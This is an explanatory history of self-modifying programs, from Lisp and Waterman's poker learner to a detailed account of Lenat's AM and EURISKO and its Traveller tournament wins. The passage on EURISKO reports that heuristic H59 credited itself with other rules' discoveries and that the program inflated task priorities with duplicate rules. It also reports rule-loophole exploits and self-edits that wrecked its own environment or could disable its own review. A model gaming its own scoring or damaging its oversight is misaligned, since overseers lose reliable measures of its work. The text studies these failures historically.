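# Self-modifying reasoning systems from EURISKO to the Gödel machine

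## What a program needs in order to change itself

A self-modifying program changes, while it runs, the rules or code that govern its own later behaviour. Researchers in artificial intelligence have long hoped to build programs that improve by revising their own methods. EURISKO, the Gödel machine and recent coding agents are among the best-known attempts. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, rewrote its own rules of thumb. The Gödel machine, a theoretical design from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will be beneficial. The coding agents use a language model to edit their own source code, then keep the edits that do well on tests.

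A system that changes itself needs some record of itself to work on. This record, called a self-model, is whatever the system stores about its own rules, code, resources or performance and can consult when it acts. It can be as simple as a list of rules or as detailed as the complete source code. Calling it a self-model does not imply that the system is aware.

### Programs as data

A program can change itself because a stored-program computer keeps instructions in the same memory as the numbers they work on. Engineers had to rewire the earliest electronic machines by hand for each new job. The first electronic stored-program computer ran at Manchester on 21 June 1948, according to the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing*, a biographical timeline of the mathematician. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing compared the machine to a human clerk who calculates from a book of rules,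 with part of the machine's memory replacing the book.

In its basic design, a computer holds instructions in memory as numbers, just as it holds data. A program can therefore read and overwrite its own instructions the same way it updates a payroll record, and the processor will execute the new instructions the next time it reaches them.

Editing raw machine code is easy to do and hard to do usefully, since one changed number can turn an addition into a jump to nowhere. Lisp, the programming language that John McCarthy devised at MIT in 1958, gave programs a much better grip on their own text. Lisp stores expressions as nested lists. McCarthy (1979), in *History of Lisp*, gives the example of x + 3y + z, which becomes

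`(PLUS X (TIMES 3 Y) Z)`

The operator comes first and each term is an item in the list, so a program can fetch 3y by taking the third item. Lisp programs have this form too. In *The Roots of Lisp*, Graham (2002) counts the use of one simple structure for both code and data among McCarthy's key ideas. A running program can take the list above, swap TIMES for PLUS, and run the result as code by passing it to `eval`, the function that computes the value of any Lisp expression.

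McCarthy wrote `eval` for a theoretical paper, not as a tool for self-modification. He wanted to show that a Lisp function able to run any Lisp program was shorter and clearer than the equivalent in Turing's mathematical model of a computer. This required a way to write Lisp functions as Lisp data, and he had not considered that anyone might program in that notation. Then a colleague, S. R. Russell, noticed that `eval` could serve as an interpreter and coded it by hand.

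### Learning inside a fixed procedure

Most programs that learn leave their own procedure alone. Arthur Samuel's checkers program is a classic case. One version, as Waterman (1968), in *Machine Learning of Heuristics*, describes it, scored each board position with a linear polynomial:

V = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures a feature of the position, such as an advantage in pieces, and each w is a weight. Samuel's program compared its own choices with moves from books of expert play and corrected its scoring to match. Experience changed the weights but not the search through possible moves or the method that adjusted the weights. Schmidhuber makes the same criticism of traditional learning algorithms in general, which he says improve some limited policy through experience but cannot modify themselves, so people have to invent better ones.

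The boundary between changing data and changing the program is blurry. Any change to a weight alters later behaviour, and any rule that a program can edit is data to the interpreter that runs it. Every self-modifying program also depends on some layer that stays fixed, even if that layer is only the hardware. Programs differ in how much of their decision procedure they can modify, and in whether they can also modify their learning method.

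### Waterman's poker player

Donald Waterman's doctoral thesis at Stanford describes a program that only just counts as self-modifying. It played draw poker and revised its own betting heuristics. A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests what to try or avoid, without a guarantee. The usual definitions of the time also required a heuristic to reduce the search for a solution. Waterman dropped that condition because a program that invents and discards its own heuristics must be able to include bad ones.

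A program cannot revise a rule that it cannot locate, and in most programs of the 1960s the heuristics were so entangled with the rest of the code that even a careful reader could hardly list them. Waterman separated the heuristics in his poker program from the rest of the code and kept them in an ordered list of rules, each with a condition on the left and an action on the right. The conditions referred to seven quantities: the value of the program's hand, the money in the pot, the last bet, the ratio of the pot to the last bet, the number of cards the opponent had replaced, and estimates of how conservatively the opponent played and how easily the opponent could be bluffed. The program acted on the first rule in the list whose condition matched. Separate rules defined the terms in the conditions, such as what counts as a large pot.

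The program began training with a single rule, which was to bet at random in every situation. After each bet, a human trainer either accepted it or supplied a better decision, the quantities that mattered, and the reason they mattered ("the pot is large"). The program built a rule from this advice, then looked for an existing rule of the same form above the one that had caused the error. If it found one, it broadened that rule to cover the new case. Otherwise it looked for one further down the list, and if it found one there, it narrowed the faulty rule and any others in the way so that they no longer caught the case. If both searches failed, it inserted the new rule directly above the faulty one.

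In one of Waterman's examples, a rule adds 2 to a quantity B when A is low and C is above 9. The trainer recommends the same action in a case where A is low and C is 7. The program lowers the threshold for C to 6 instead of adding a new rule. A constant, K, limits how far a threshold may move. In the example K is 3, and only the programmer can change it.

The hard part is credit assignment, which means deciding which parts of a system deserve credit or blame for a result. In poker the problem arises at two levels, because only some of the bets in a hand make it go badly, and only some of the rules produce each bet. Waterman illustrates the danger of assigning credit wrongly with an earlier program by R. M. Friedberg, which generated short programs at random, ran them, and made individual instructions more likely to recur when the whole program had succeeded. It learned to solve simple problems,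 but took much longer than pure chance would have. Marvin Minsky's explanation, which Waterman adopts, was that it credited single instructions for successes that groups of instructions had produced.

The ordered list gave Waterman a workable way to find the rule behind a bad bet, because exactly one rule had fired. He relied on the trainer, who judged every bet separately, to find the bad bet in a hand. The trainer was the program's evaluator, the part of a system or its surroundings that decides whether a change stays.

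The method improved the program's play. Waterman tested each version against the same experienced player over 25 hands, then over the same hands with the sides exchanged, so that neither benefited from better cards. With only the random rule, the program won 71% less than the player. After training by a human, it had 26 rules and won 6.8% less. One opponent and 50 hands are too little evidence to distinguish between versions of similar skill, but luck is unlikely to explain an improvement this large.

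Another version learned without the trainer. Waterman gave it logical statements about poker, and once both hands had been shown, it used them to work out which bet would have earned the most. When a player folds, however, the opponent's cards stay hidden, so no later evidence could have corrected a bad rule for folding. Waterman therefore made the program call (match the bet and see the cards) during learning whenever it would otherwise have folded, and then check whether folding would have been right. The bad folding rule is an early and harmless example of a rule that could survive because its results were hidden from the evaluator.

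Behind an evaluator stands some idea of what counts as better. A utility function makes that idea formal: it is a measure of how good an outcome is, for the system to maximise. The trainerless poker program tried to maximise its score. Schmidhuber offers a more general example, the total reward that a machine can expect to collect from the present time t to the end of its life at time T:

u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

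Here r is the reward at each step and E is the average over the environment's possible responses. The evaluator can favor different behavior from the utility function. In poker, for example, a trainer's approval is only a stand-in for winning money, and a poor trainer would teach the program to lose.

### A program that contains its own description

Waterman's program stored its betting rules in a form it could edit, but had no such description of the procedure that revised them. Could a program hold a full description of itself, down to the last line? At first sight it could not. The description would be part of the program, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. One line of Python is enough to remove the worry:

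`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

When run, the program prints exactly that line. The text in quotation marks, which the program names `c`, is a template for the whole program, with a gap, `%r`, where the text itself should go. The command at the end fills the gap in `c` with `c`, adds quotation marks, and prints the result. (The doubled `%%` is Python's way of writing a plain `%` in a template.) The program uses one finite text twice, as the template and as what fills it, so the text never has to contain a copy of itself and the regress never starts. Programmers call a program like this a quine, after the philosopher W. V. O. Quine.

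Stephen Kleene had proved the general result in 1938, a decade before the Manchester machine ran. In modern terms, his recursion theorem starts from any computable procedure Q that takes two inputs, the text of a program and some further data y. There is then always a program p such that, for every y,

p(y) = Q(p, y)

The program p behaves as if it had received its own source code along with the data. Depending on the choice of Q, p can print that code, simulate itself for a thousand steps, or produce an edited version of itself.

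An ordinary program doesn't need this construction, because it can read its own source file. The construction matters when a system must contain a description of itself from the start, as the Gödel machine does in its axioms.

Even with a full copy of its own code, a program may be unable to work out what a proposed edit would do. Henry Rice proved in 1951 that no general method can determine, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, such as halting on every input, unless all programs have that property or none do. For a particular edit, the program may still be able to determine the effect by trying the edit out or by finding a proof.

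### Proof and its limits

A formal proof takes place inside a formal system, which consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a machine to check every step. The proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so its proofs are worthless as a guide. Kurt Gödel published two theorems about formal systems in 1931, and the wording here follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. The first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system that can handle a certain amount of elementary arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some statements in its own language. The second is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

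Gödel showed that some truths cannot be proved within a given formal system, not that they are beyond all proof. A statement that one system cannot prove is provable in another, if only in one that adopts it as an axiom, and mathematicians can give good arguments from outside for the consistency of many systems. The restriction matters when a reasoner has only its own axioms to rely on, as does a program that must justify changes to itself by its own proofs.

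### Four questions

Self-modifying systems differ in so many details that it helps to ask the same things of each:

- What does the system represent about itself?
- What may it change?
- What must a change pass before the system keeps it?
- What lies out of its reach?

The version of Waterman's poker player that had a human trainer represented its betting rules and the definitions of their terms. It could add rules, widen or narrow them, and move thresholds within the limit K. Changes faced almost no checks. The trainer's advice went straight into the list of rules, and bad advice would have stayed there until the trainer objected to a later bet. The program could not change the repair procedure, K itself, the choice of the seven quantities, or the formulas that estimated the opponent's habits. Code that the self-modifying part of a system cannot alter is called protected code, and it made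 up most of this program. Waterman hoped to reduce it, and proposed as further work a program that would learn those formulas for itself.

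## How EURISKO represented and rewrote its own rules

Lenat built EURISKO to overcome a limit of his earlier program, AM (1976), which invented mathematical concepts and looked for patterns among them but could not invent heuristics, or rules of thumb. When AM moved from sets to numbers, it still had only the heuristics Lenat had written for sets. EURISKO stored its heuristics in a form that other heuristics could read and edit, so it could try to improve them as it worked.

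### How AM found new concepts

AM began with 115 concepts from set theory and 243 heuristics, as Lenat reports in *The Nature of Heuristics* (1982). Each concept was a record with about 20 fields, such as its definition, examples and generalizations. Most fields started empty, which gave AM about 2,000 small tasks. It listed them on an agenda, with the reasons for doing each one, and worked on whichever had the best reasons. The heuristics then filled in the field, proposed further tasks or defined a new concept.

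Many of the new concepts came from edits to the Lisp definitions of old ones. One such edit took AM from sets to numbers. AM had tested Set-Equality, which checks whether two sets have the same members, on random pairs of sets, and the answer was almost always false. One heuristic responded to rarely true tests by proposing a looser version. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, gives the definition that AM had to loosen, which in essence is:

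1. If both sets are empty, return true.
2. Pick an element of the first set. If there is none, return false.
3. Check that the element is also in the second set. If not, return false.
4. Remove the element from both sets and start again.

AM dropped step 3 and changed step 4 so that it removes any one element from each set. The new test empties both sets one element at a time, without comparing members, and returns true if they run out together, which happens exactly when they are the same size. This gave AM the concept of cardinality, the number of elements in a set, and AM went on to arithmetic and the theory of divisors.

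AM's early success did not last. Of the first 200 concepts it defined, 125 were good, meaning that mathematicians had already named them and AM had found something nontrivial about them. Of the next 300, only 29 were good. AM's heuristics for sets gave poor guidance in number theory, where it spent time on concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat added one rule by hand that favored conjectures linking a concept to the terms in its own definition, such as primes to multiplication rather than to addition. With the rule, AM found 27 good concepts and 220 poor ones, compared with 29 and 271 without it. By Lenat's figures, this raised the success rate from 9% to 11%, and he concluded that AM would need a few tens of such rules to maintain its original rate.

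Lenat hoped that a program could find heuristics for itself. If heuristics could edit the definitions of mathematical concepts, perhaps they could edit other heuristics in the same way. He tried this repeatedly, but the new rules were almost always useless or worse.

In *EURISKO*, the main paper on the later program, Lenat traces the failure to the code that the heuristics had to edit. Strictly speaking, AM explored short Lisp programs, though it seemed to explore mathematics. Lisp has its roots in mathematical notation for functions, so many useful mathematical ideas take only a line or two of Lisp to define. A small change to a short, meaningful definition has a fair chance of producing another meaningful definition. For example, AM could generalize the concept of a set of sets by replacing "Set" with "List" in a two-line definition, and the result still made sense.

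Heuristics did not fit Lisp nearly as well. Each had two executable parts, an IF and a THEN, and many of these ran to more than a page of code. Deleting a step or swapping a word in a page of code usually breaks it. AM had the same problem late in its runs, when its concept definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

Lenat formed this explanation after the fact, from the same programs it explains, and concedes that the argument is circular. The 1982 paper had attributed AM's decline to missing heuristics, and the trial with the extra rule gives that view some support. No comparable trial varied only the length of the definitions. Critics disputed how far AM's discoveries were its own.

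### Splitting rules into small slots

To remedy this, Lenat broke up the long blocks of code. He looked through the IF and THEN parts of existing rules for code that did the same job, and gave each job its own field, called a slot, in the record, or unit, that held the rule. Many rules, for example, printed a message just before they finished. Lenat added a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing code there, and shortened it by leaving out the details that every rule shared. He did the same for other types of test and action until no rule had a plain IF or THEN. The average block of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and the editing operations that had ruined the old rules began to produce a high proportion of good ones.

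One of EURISKO's rules closely resembles the one that had sent AM toward numbers. It looks for a predicate (a true-or-false test) that is rarely true, and proposes looser versions. Lenat prints the rule with several dozen slots, including these:

| Slot | Contents, for a predicate P |
|---|---|
| If-truly-relevant | P is true much less often than the average predicate |
| If-resources-available | At least 10 seconds of processor time and 300 memory cells |
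| Then-add-task-to-agenda | Find generalizations of P |
| Then-modify-slots | Cut the Worth of P by 10%, raise that of its generalizations by 20% |
| Worth | 600 |
| Origin | A specialization of the rule Modify-predicate |
| History | Average running time 9.4 seconds |

The first four slots make the rule work, and the last three describe it. Because other rules can read those last three, they are part of EURISKO's self-model. Worth is EURISKO's score, from 0 to 1000, for how valuable a unit is.

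Small slots make editing safer because a slot's name indicates what kind of code it holds. The slot ThenDefineNewConcepts, for example, always holds a series of calls that create and fill in new units. An editing rule can make a sensible change there without analyzing the whole heuristic.

Editing a heuristic must also change the code that runs. EURISKO treated the runnable version of a heuristic as one more slot, and computed it only when it was needed. The slot's definition specified how to build it from the rule's complete code, which was built from the IF code and the THEN code, and so on down to the small slots that the unit stored. EURISKO then saved the result to avoid repeating the work. If a rule later edited one of the small slots, the program automatically updated everything built from it, so the heuristic behaved differently the next time it ran.

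With the right slots, EURISKO could express a whole heuristic in a single word. In its records, the concepts used to define a new concept often reappeared in the best conjectures about it. Primes, for example, are defined in terms of divisors, and good conjectures about primes tend to involve divisors too. One rule looked for slots whose contents overlapped in this way. It added the name of one slot, GoodConjecUnits, to a list in the unit that described another slot, DefinedUsing. From then on, whenever EURISKO defined a concept using division, it looked for conjectures linking the two. Lenat counts this as a new heuristic, although the program had added only one word and a note of which rule had justified it.

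EURISKO could also change its set of slots. When it worked on computer chips, its Parts slot filled with dozens and sometimes hundreds of entries, and the program replaced it with narrower slots such as Gates and DopedRegions. Lenat found that EURISKO added about one new kind of slot for every seven new heuristics.

### Units, agendas and loops

EURISKO represented mathematical concepts, weapons, heuristics and its users as units. Every kind of slot also had its own unit. The unit for IsA, the slot that lists the classes a thing belongs to, recorded that Lenat created it at 12:01 on 4 April 1979 and that it took up 500 words of memory.

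This made some statements ambiguous. If the unit for ships has the size "large", the ships may be large or the unit may take up a lot of memory. Lenat solved this by putting "My" in front of any slot that describes the unit as a data structure. For example, EnergyGun, a unit for a weapon in the war game Traveller, had one score for the weapon, Worth, and another for the unit itself, MyWorth. Both started at 500. Worth measured how useful energy guns were on ships, and it fell to 100 because simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armor to be immune to them. MyWorth measured how useful the unit had been to the program, and it fell to 400 after EURISKO spent time looking for analogies between energy guns and other weapons and found little.

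AM had one agenda, but EURISKO had one for each broad topic, such as games or number theory. When a rule proposed a task, the program followed links from the task's subject to more general concepts until it reached one or more topics, and put the task on their agendas. A task about palindromes, for example, went on the agendas for both number theory and aesthetics.

EURISKO ran as three nested loops, each of which selected something, executed it, and reviewed the result. The outer loop chose a topic and stayed with it for minutes or, rarely, days of processor time. The middle loop chose a task from that topic's agenda, and the inner loop chose a heuristic and ran it, typically for about a minute. Before starting a task, EURISKO rechecked the reasons for it, since some might be out of date, and put the task back if its priority had dropped below that of the next one. Afterwards it recorded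 how many rules had succeeded and how much time and memory they had used. If a task had failed, the review could add other tasks that might help it succeed later.

EURISKO also stored the select-execute-review pattern as a unit, and it stored the three loops as specialized versions of that unit. In principle, a heuristic could therefore edit the loop that was running it.

Heuristics that worked on other heuristics had no special status. A rule that lowered the Worth of anything with consistently worthless results could apply to a mathematical function, to another rule or to itself. Lenat saw no advantage in a separate class of "metarules". EURISKO created that class anyway, mainly for what Lenat calls aesthetic reasons, and kept it after finding that rules usually took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. Lenat later realized that this was because the program needs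 only some examples of a concept to test it, but may have to create and test a dozen concepts to test a rule. The class was only a label, and the rules in it still worked on both ordinary concepts and other rules.

### A rule applied to itself

Lenat (1981) kept a log of a run that began at 1:28 a.m. on 20 March 1981. The first tasks were routine. One was to find examples of perfect squares. EURISKO paused that task, ran the squaring function 200 times, and then resumed it.

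At task 17 the program reached the unit for H1, a heuristic described as "Specialize a sometimes-useful action". H1 looks for any action that has produced some valuable results but mostly poor ones, and proposes narrower versions that might produce mainly good results. H1's own record fitted this description, since more than four-fifths of its results had been "trash". H1 therefore applied to itself and added a task to the agenda to find specializations of H1.

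Other rules carried out the task by choosing slots of H1 at random and making a small change in each. By task 27 they had produced five variants:

| Variant | Slot changed | Change |
|---|---|---|
| H1-1 | Abbrev | Deletes two words from the short description |
| H1-2 | ThenAddToAgenda | Asks for "SubSlots" instead of "Specializations" |
| H1-3 | ThenConjecture | Scores its conjectures using the Worth of H1-2 instead of H1 |
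| H1-4 | ThenPrintToUser | Lowers the threshold for printing a message from 13 to 9 |
| H1-5 | IfPotentiallyRelevant | Considers only actions with directly recorded applications |

H1-1 and H1-4 work exactly as the original does. H1-3 changes a score, and only H1-2 and H1-5 change which tasks the rule proposes or when it fires. The report on H1-2 is unreliable because the program's message describes replacing "H1" with "H1-1", but the code printed underneath shows the change to "SubSlots". EURISKO later looked for applications of all five variants and reported none.

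EURISKO next tried to vary the slots themselves, because H1 might have specialized better if more kinds of slot had existed. One of these slots was Worth, which the program used for all its scoring. EURISKO copied the Worth unit and gave the copy a Worth of 272 instead of the original's 300.

The run stopped with an error soon after task 118, and the log then records a session of editing rules by hand. One rule on the screen deletes any concept that has led to a lot of garbage and whose Worth is 175 or less. Before each deletion, it runs a set of "hindsight rules" on the concept, which gives EURISKO a chance to learn from the failure.

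Lenat (1981) also kept a log from 29 March, when EURISKO was more selective. When it specialized H1 again, it chose slots that had a high Worth or were "criterial", meaning they define what a unit does instead of just describing it. It no longer changed H1's short description, though one of the five new variants still differed from H1 only in its print threshold. Another rule, H19, destroyed new units that duplicated old ones.

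This time some of the variants evidently fired. When EURISKO came to H19, it printed the same proposal four times, to specialize H19, as one would expect from H1 and the three variants whose conditions were unchanged. One of the three variants specified "SubSlots", and its proposal became a separate task with a priority of 432. The other three proposals merged into a single task with three reasons and a priority of 632. Elsewhere in the log a second reason adds 100 to a task's priority, so EURISKO seems to have counted near-identical copies of a rule as independent support for the same idea.

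EURISKO then produced variants of H19. One differed from the original only in its Worth, which was raised from 150 to 814. The program deleted this variant as a duplicate because Worth is not a criterial slot. It had no similarly simple way to stop H59, the heuristic that credited itself with other heuristics' discoveries.

Lenat gives totals for a larger experiment of the same kind, in which EURISKO applied a rule that the paper calls H13 to itself. H13 does much the same job as H1 in the logs, proposing narrower versions of anything only occasionally useful. Lenat then kept the four new heuristics with the highest Worth and ran the program again from the start. Two of them limited specialization to criterial or highly rated slots, one protected the word "and" in the conditions of rules, and one destroyed any new unit whose criterial slots matched those of an old one.

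| Variants of the rule | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially more useful | 2 | 2 |
| Same as the original | 4 | 4 |
| Fire less often but do the same | 180 | 9 |
| Would practically never fire | 107 | 20 |
| Harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 298 | 39 |

The second run took 75 tasks and 9 minutes of processor time, compared with 500 tasks and 34 minutes for the first. This is good evidence that EURISKO's changes to its own rules could make it more efficient. But the changes did not help it find more good rules, and they barely reduced the number of harmful ones, which Lenat could remove only by adding more rules by hand.

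### Learning from a bad edit

Lenat traces the rule that protected "and" to a mistake involving a heuristic called H12. H12 had succeeded so often that another rule prompted EURISKO to generalize it. H12 had a slot called IfPotentiallyRelevant, a quick check that ruled out hopeless cases before the slower and stricter IfTrulyRelevant. The quick check joined its conditions with AND, so all of them had to hold. EURISKO replaced AND with OR, so that any one was enough.

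The new version passed the quick check much more often, but the strict check was unchanged and rejected all the extra cases. The edited rule never did anything that H12 would not have done, and its quick check was no faster.

EURISKO deleted the variant and wrote several rules that would each have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in an If slot of a heuristic, another prohibited generalizing the IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and a third prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these rules were bound to be too broad because they were all based on a single failure. The program therefore followed each new rule only with a certain probability and recorded how well it worked. The first rule and a variant of the second became permanent.

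The 1982 paper gives another version, which may describe a separate incident. In it, EURISKO edited H13, a rule whose quick check requires that the task is to specialize something and that no slot has yet been chosen. EURISKO replaced "and" with the function TheFirstOf, which ignores everything after the first condition. The rule then fired even when a slot had already been chosen, and flooded the program with new tasks and concepts. Another heuristic responded to the flood by destroying the faulty rule, and EURISKO wrote the ban on replacing "and".

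In both accounts, EURISKO put a new rule to use first and then judged it by its results. This method works well when the damage is visible and easy to trace. It also depended on Lenat's preparation, because the program wrote its preventive rules by filling in existing templates.

At least once, a EURISKO rule produced a better version of itself that replaced it. Lenat's *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* describes a heuristic, R26, that looks for a concept in which a usually dull slot has more interesting contents than a usually interesting one. It then defines a new concept with those contents in the more prominent slot. R26 was slow and tended to create a lot of work, so processor time, usually a dull matter, was unusually important in its own case. When R26 was applied to itself, it produced a version that also checked whether there was plenty of time before the next task. The new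 version did better, the Worth of the original declined, and EURISKO eventually archived the original.

### Editing its own Lisp code

EURISKO's heuristics relied on underlying Lisp functions, and Lenat wanted the program to be able to improve those too. He gave it units for 200 of the most common functions in Interlisp, the version of Lisp it ran on. These included EQ, which checks whether two expressions refer to the same object in memory, and EQUAL, which also returns true for separate objects with the same contents, such as two copies of a list.

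Lenat did not tell the program how EQ and EQUAL were related. EURISKO tried both functions on many examples and conjectured, correctly, that EQ was a special case of EQUAL. One heuristic then suggested adding an EQ test at the start of EQUAL to save time. Lenat was surprised that this worked. The speedup exposed a small Interlisp bug that had made EQUAL needlessly slow when it compared an object with itself. The bug was soon fixed.

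EURISKO next went through its own code, replacing EQUAL with EQ in some places and EQ with EQUAL in others. Switching to EQUAL was mostly useless, and switching to EQ mostly caused bugs, because EQ fails wherever the program needs to recognize two copies of a list as the same. A few of the changes were real improvements. The program made a similar discovery about NCONC, which joins lists faster than APPEND but alters one of the originals, and then defined a class of fast but dangerous functions.

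Comparing EQ and EQUAL also led EURISKO to the concept of an atom, Lisp's term for a basic item such as a symbol, as opposed to a list. As a result, the program began to overwrite part of the atoms themselves, which wrecked the Lisp environment it was running in, and Lenat found this hard to prevent.

AND also caused trouble when EURISKO generalized functions by deleting conditions. Lisp checks the conditions in an AND from left to right and stops at the first false one, so an early condition can ensure that a later one runs only when it should. Some deletions removed this protection. In a chip-design run, EURISKO deleted the checks that kept a search within the edges of a grid, so the right edge joined the left. The resulting memory cell was remarkably small but would work only on the surface of a Möbius strip. EURISKO eventually formed a heuristic that conditions are safer to delete when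 their order does not matter.

Lenat found that EURISKO edited code successfully only when the code was in units, where each piece was short and had a known purpose. He had hoped to give each of the program's functions a unit, but only about half had one. EURISKO therefore had a detailed model of its heuristics and slots but an incomplete model of the underlying functions. It could run a function that had no unit, but it had no description of the function's purpose or expected running time, and no small, labeled parts to edit.

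The control loops did have units, which were useful for monitoring. EURISKO could show a user what it was doing and why, and it could detect a possible infinite loop from its records of normal running times. It also found and corrected many new rules whose quick check took longer than their strict one.

Lenat's original reason for storing the loops this way was to let EURISKO improve them, but this never worked. Every time the program tried to change its own control code, it introduced bugs, which Lenat attributed to its limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. Trial and error is also riskier with control code than with heuristics. When a heuristic is bad, the loops keep running and can record its poor results, but a bad edit to a loop can disable the review that would have caught it.

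## What EURISKO achieved, and how much of it was the program's own work

EURISKO's best-known success was in the war game Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron. Lenat won the game's national championships in 1981 and 1982 with fleets that the program helped design. He also ran the program on mathematics, chip design and several smaller subjects, with mixed results. Nearly all the evidence comes from Lenat's own reports, and few other people ever saw the program run, so it is hard to separate EURISKO's work from his.

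### Two tournaments

In the game Trillion Credit Squadron, players spend a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. They set about 50 features for each type of ship, such as its armor, engines and weapons. The battles need little tactical skill, so the better fleet usually wins. The game suited EURISKO because the program could simulate a battle in 2 to 30 minutes, and because there were far too many possible fleets for anyone to check every one.

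Lenat had never played the game or seen anyone play it. He worked from the rulebooks, which ran to about 200 pages, and added 146 units to EURISKO by hand. Some were as general as Game and Weapon, and others described details such as the damage from a meson gun. He also supplied a starting fleet of 20 large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armored, with one enormous gun. The game's designers had concluded from their own computer model that about 20 huge ships was best, and most players at the tournament brought similar fleets.

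EURISKO made random changes to the fleet, discarded illegal designs, and simulated battles between the new version and older ones. After each battle it compared the two fleets and wrote several rules, each of which would have favored the winning design. It tested these rules against its records of past battles. If more than one rule survived, it built fleets that followed one and broke the others, and simulated more battles between them. The surviving rules limited which changes it tried next. When fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, EURISKO kept all the rules involved, lowered their Worth, and tried a very different design.

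Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the number of simulated battles at about 10,000. The fleet that came out of them had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. A rival's enormous gun could destroy any of them with one shot, but that was a poor use of such an expensive weapon. Lenat describes how a typical tournament battle went:

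| Exchanges of fire | EURISKO's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

The next exchange destroyed the last enemy ship.

The fleet also included a few unusual ships. In one simulation, a bad fleet lost everything except a lifeboat, which was so small and agile that nothing could hit it. EURISKO made such a ship a standard part of its designs, then looked for a way to destroy one in an enemy fleet. It found a slow, unarmored ship with the largest possible guidance computer and a single accelerator weapon. The weapon was useless against heavy armor but very easy to aim.

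None of the rivals had brought a lifeboat, and most of them surrendered early. The second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing. In the final, Lenat pointed out that if he were losing, he could leave his lifeboat at the front, withdraw the other ships for repairs, and then restart the battle, as often as he needed to. His opponent also did some calculations and surrendered.

Many of the program's discoveries were loopholes in the rules. For example, when a shot hit a ship's crew, the crew fell to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. Lenat acknowledges that little of this would apply to a real navy. He suggests that the program's lack of common sense helped, because human players tended to design fleets that would have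 made sense in real life.

The organizers banned repairs for 1982, which made the lifeboat almost useless. Lenat told Johnson that they published the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, which would not have been enough time for a search like the first year's. But EURISKO still had its general rules about the game, including one to choose nearly extreme values, such as 96 ships when the limit is 100. The program used this rule to design a ship with almost no defenses, which became an important part of the new fleet. Most of the 1982 ships were fast and had no armor, the reverse of the year before, and EURISKO won again.

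In his paper, finished that October, Lenat looked forward to the 1983 contest. He later told Johnson that the organizers had asked him to stay away and said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time.

### Lenat's share of the win

Lenat usually left EURISKO running overnight on one or more Xerox Lisp machines and read the results in the morning. He deleted heuristics that he thought were invalid or undesirable and rewarded those that he understood and liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the Traveller win and the program 40%. By his account, EURISKO generated all the unusual designs and identified most of them as important. He identified the rest as important himself, and removed mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of the program's time. He believed that neither he nor the program could have won alone.

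The 60/40 split is Lenat's impression, since he had no unsupervised run to compare with. He reviewed EURISKO's work about every 12 hours, or about 100 times in the 1,300 hours of processor time it had used on the game by late 1982. Even if every battle had taken the full half hour, the program could have run 24 between reviews, so Lenat can't have picked the winning designs one by one. His deletions could still have had a large effect, because each rule he left in place continued to guide the search.

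It is also unclear how much EURISKO's new rules contributed, compared with trial and error in a good simulator. Lenat reports no run with rule-writing turned off. Some of the progress was gradual, as agility fell and armor rose from one winning fleet to the next, and the lifeboat was a lucky accident. The runner-up's fleet in 1981 also had slow, heavily armored ships with few large weapons, though it was less extreme than EURISKO's. So at least one other entrant had found much of the winning idea, presumably without EURISKO's help.

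The second tournament is better evidence for the value of EURISKO's rules, because they remained useful after many of the old designs had become illegal. But Lenat doesn't say how much computing it took to design the new fleet, or how well a search from scratch would have done in the same time.

The clearest comparison of results with and without EURISKO's own rules comes from a smaller project, in which it simulated the evolution of animals. The animals competed, and the fittest produced mutated offspring. When the mutations were random, the animals barely improved. EURISKO then looked for changes that tended to occur together in successful offspring, and made later mutations more likely to combine them. It found, for example, that a decline in fighting ability tended to occur with an improvement in sensing predators. With rules like this, one animal could get thicker fur, more fat, whiter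 fur and smaller ears in a single generation, and the animals improved rapidly. Lenat gives no figures, but here the search was the same with and without the rules.

### Few new rules for mathematics

Lenat originally built EURISKO to find the mathematical heuristics that AM had lacked. For this work it began with the same set theory concepts as AM, and Lenat later added some from number theory. It had 50 heuristics, which covered most of what AM's 243 had done. People, not the program, had done this condensing, which Lenat began in 1978 with the AI pioneers Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon.

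EURISKO repeated many of AM's discoveries. It spent about half its time productively, a quarter on awful concepts, and a quarter trying to create new heuristics and slots. In about 500 hours it considered 1,000 new concepts and rated 200 of them interesting, a judgment that human inspection later confirmed. The 200 included 11 useful heuristics and 7 useful types of slot, so the program found about one good heuristic every 45 hours.

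One of the 11 heuristics came from EURISKO's work with multiplication. Multiplying numbers was quick, but the inverse operation, finding every way to factor a number, was very slow. The heuristic was that before using an inverse function even once, it is usually worth looking for a fast way to compute it. This is sensible programming advice, but it isn't specific to number theory. EURISKO found no powerful heuristic specific to either set theory or number theory.

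Lenat suggests two possible reasons for EURISKO's lack of new theorems and heuristics in mathematics. Mathematicians have explored the subjects it studied so thoroughly that little may be left to find by simple methods, or he may have organized its mathematical knowledge too rigidly and traditionally. The first reason explains the lack of new theorems better than the lack of new heuristics, since the program would have benefited from rediscovering rules that mathematicians already use.

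Lenat also tidied up many of the number theory concepts the program found. In one case, he replaced a valid but slow factoring method with a fast one.

### Chip design

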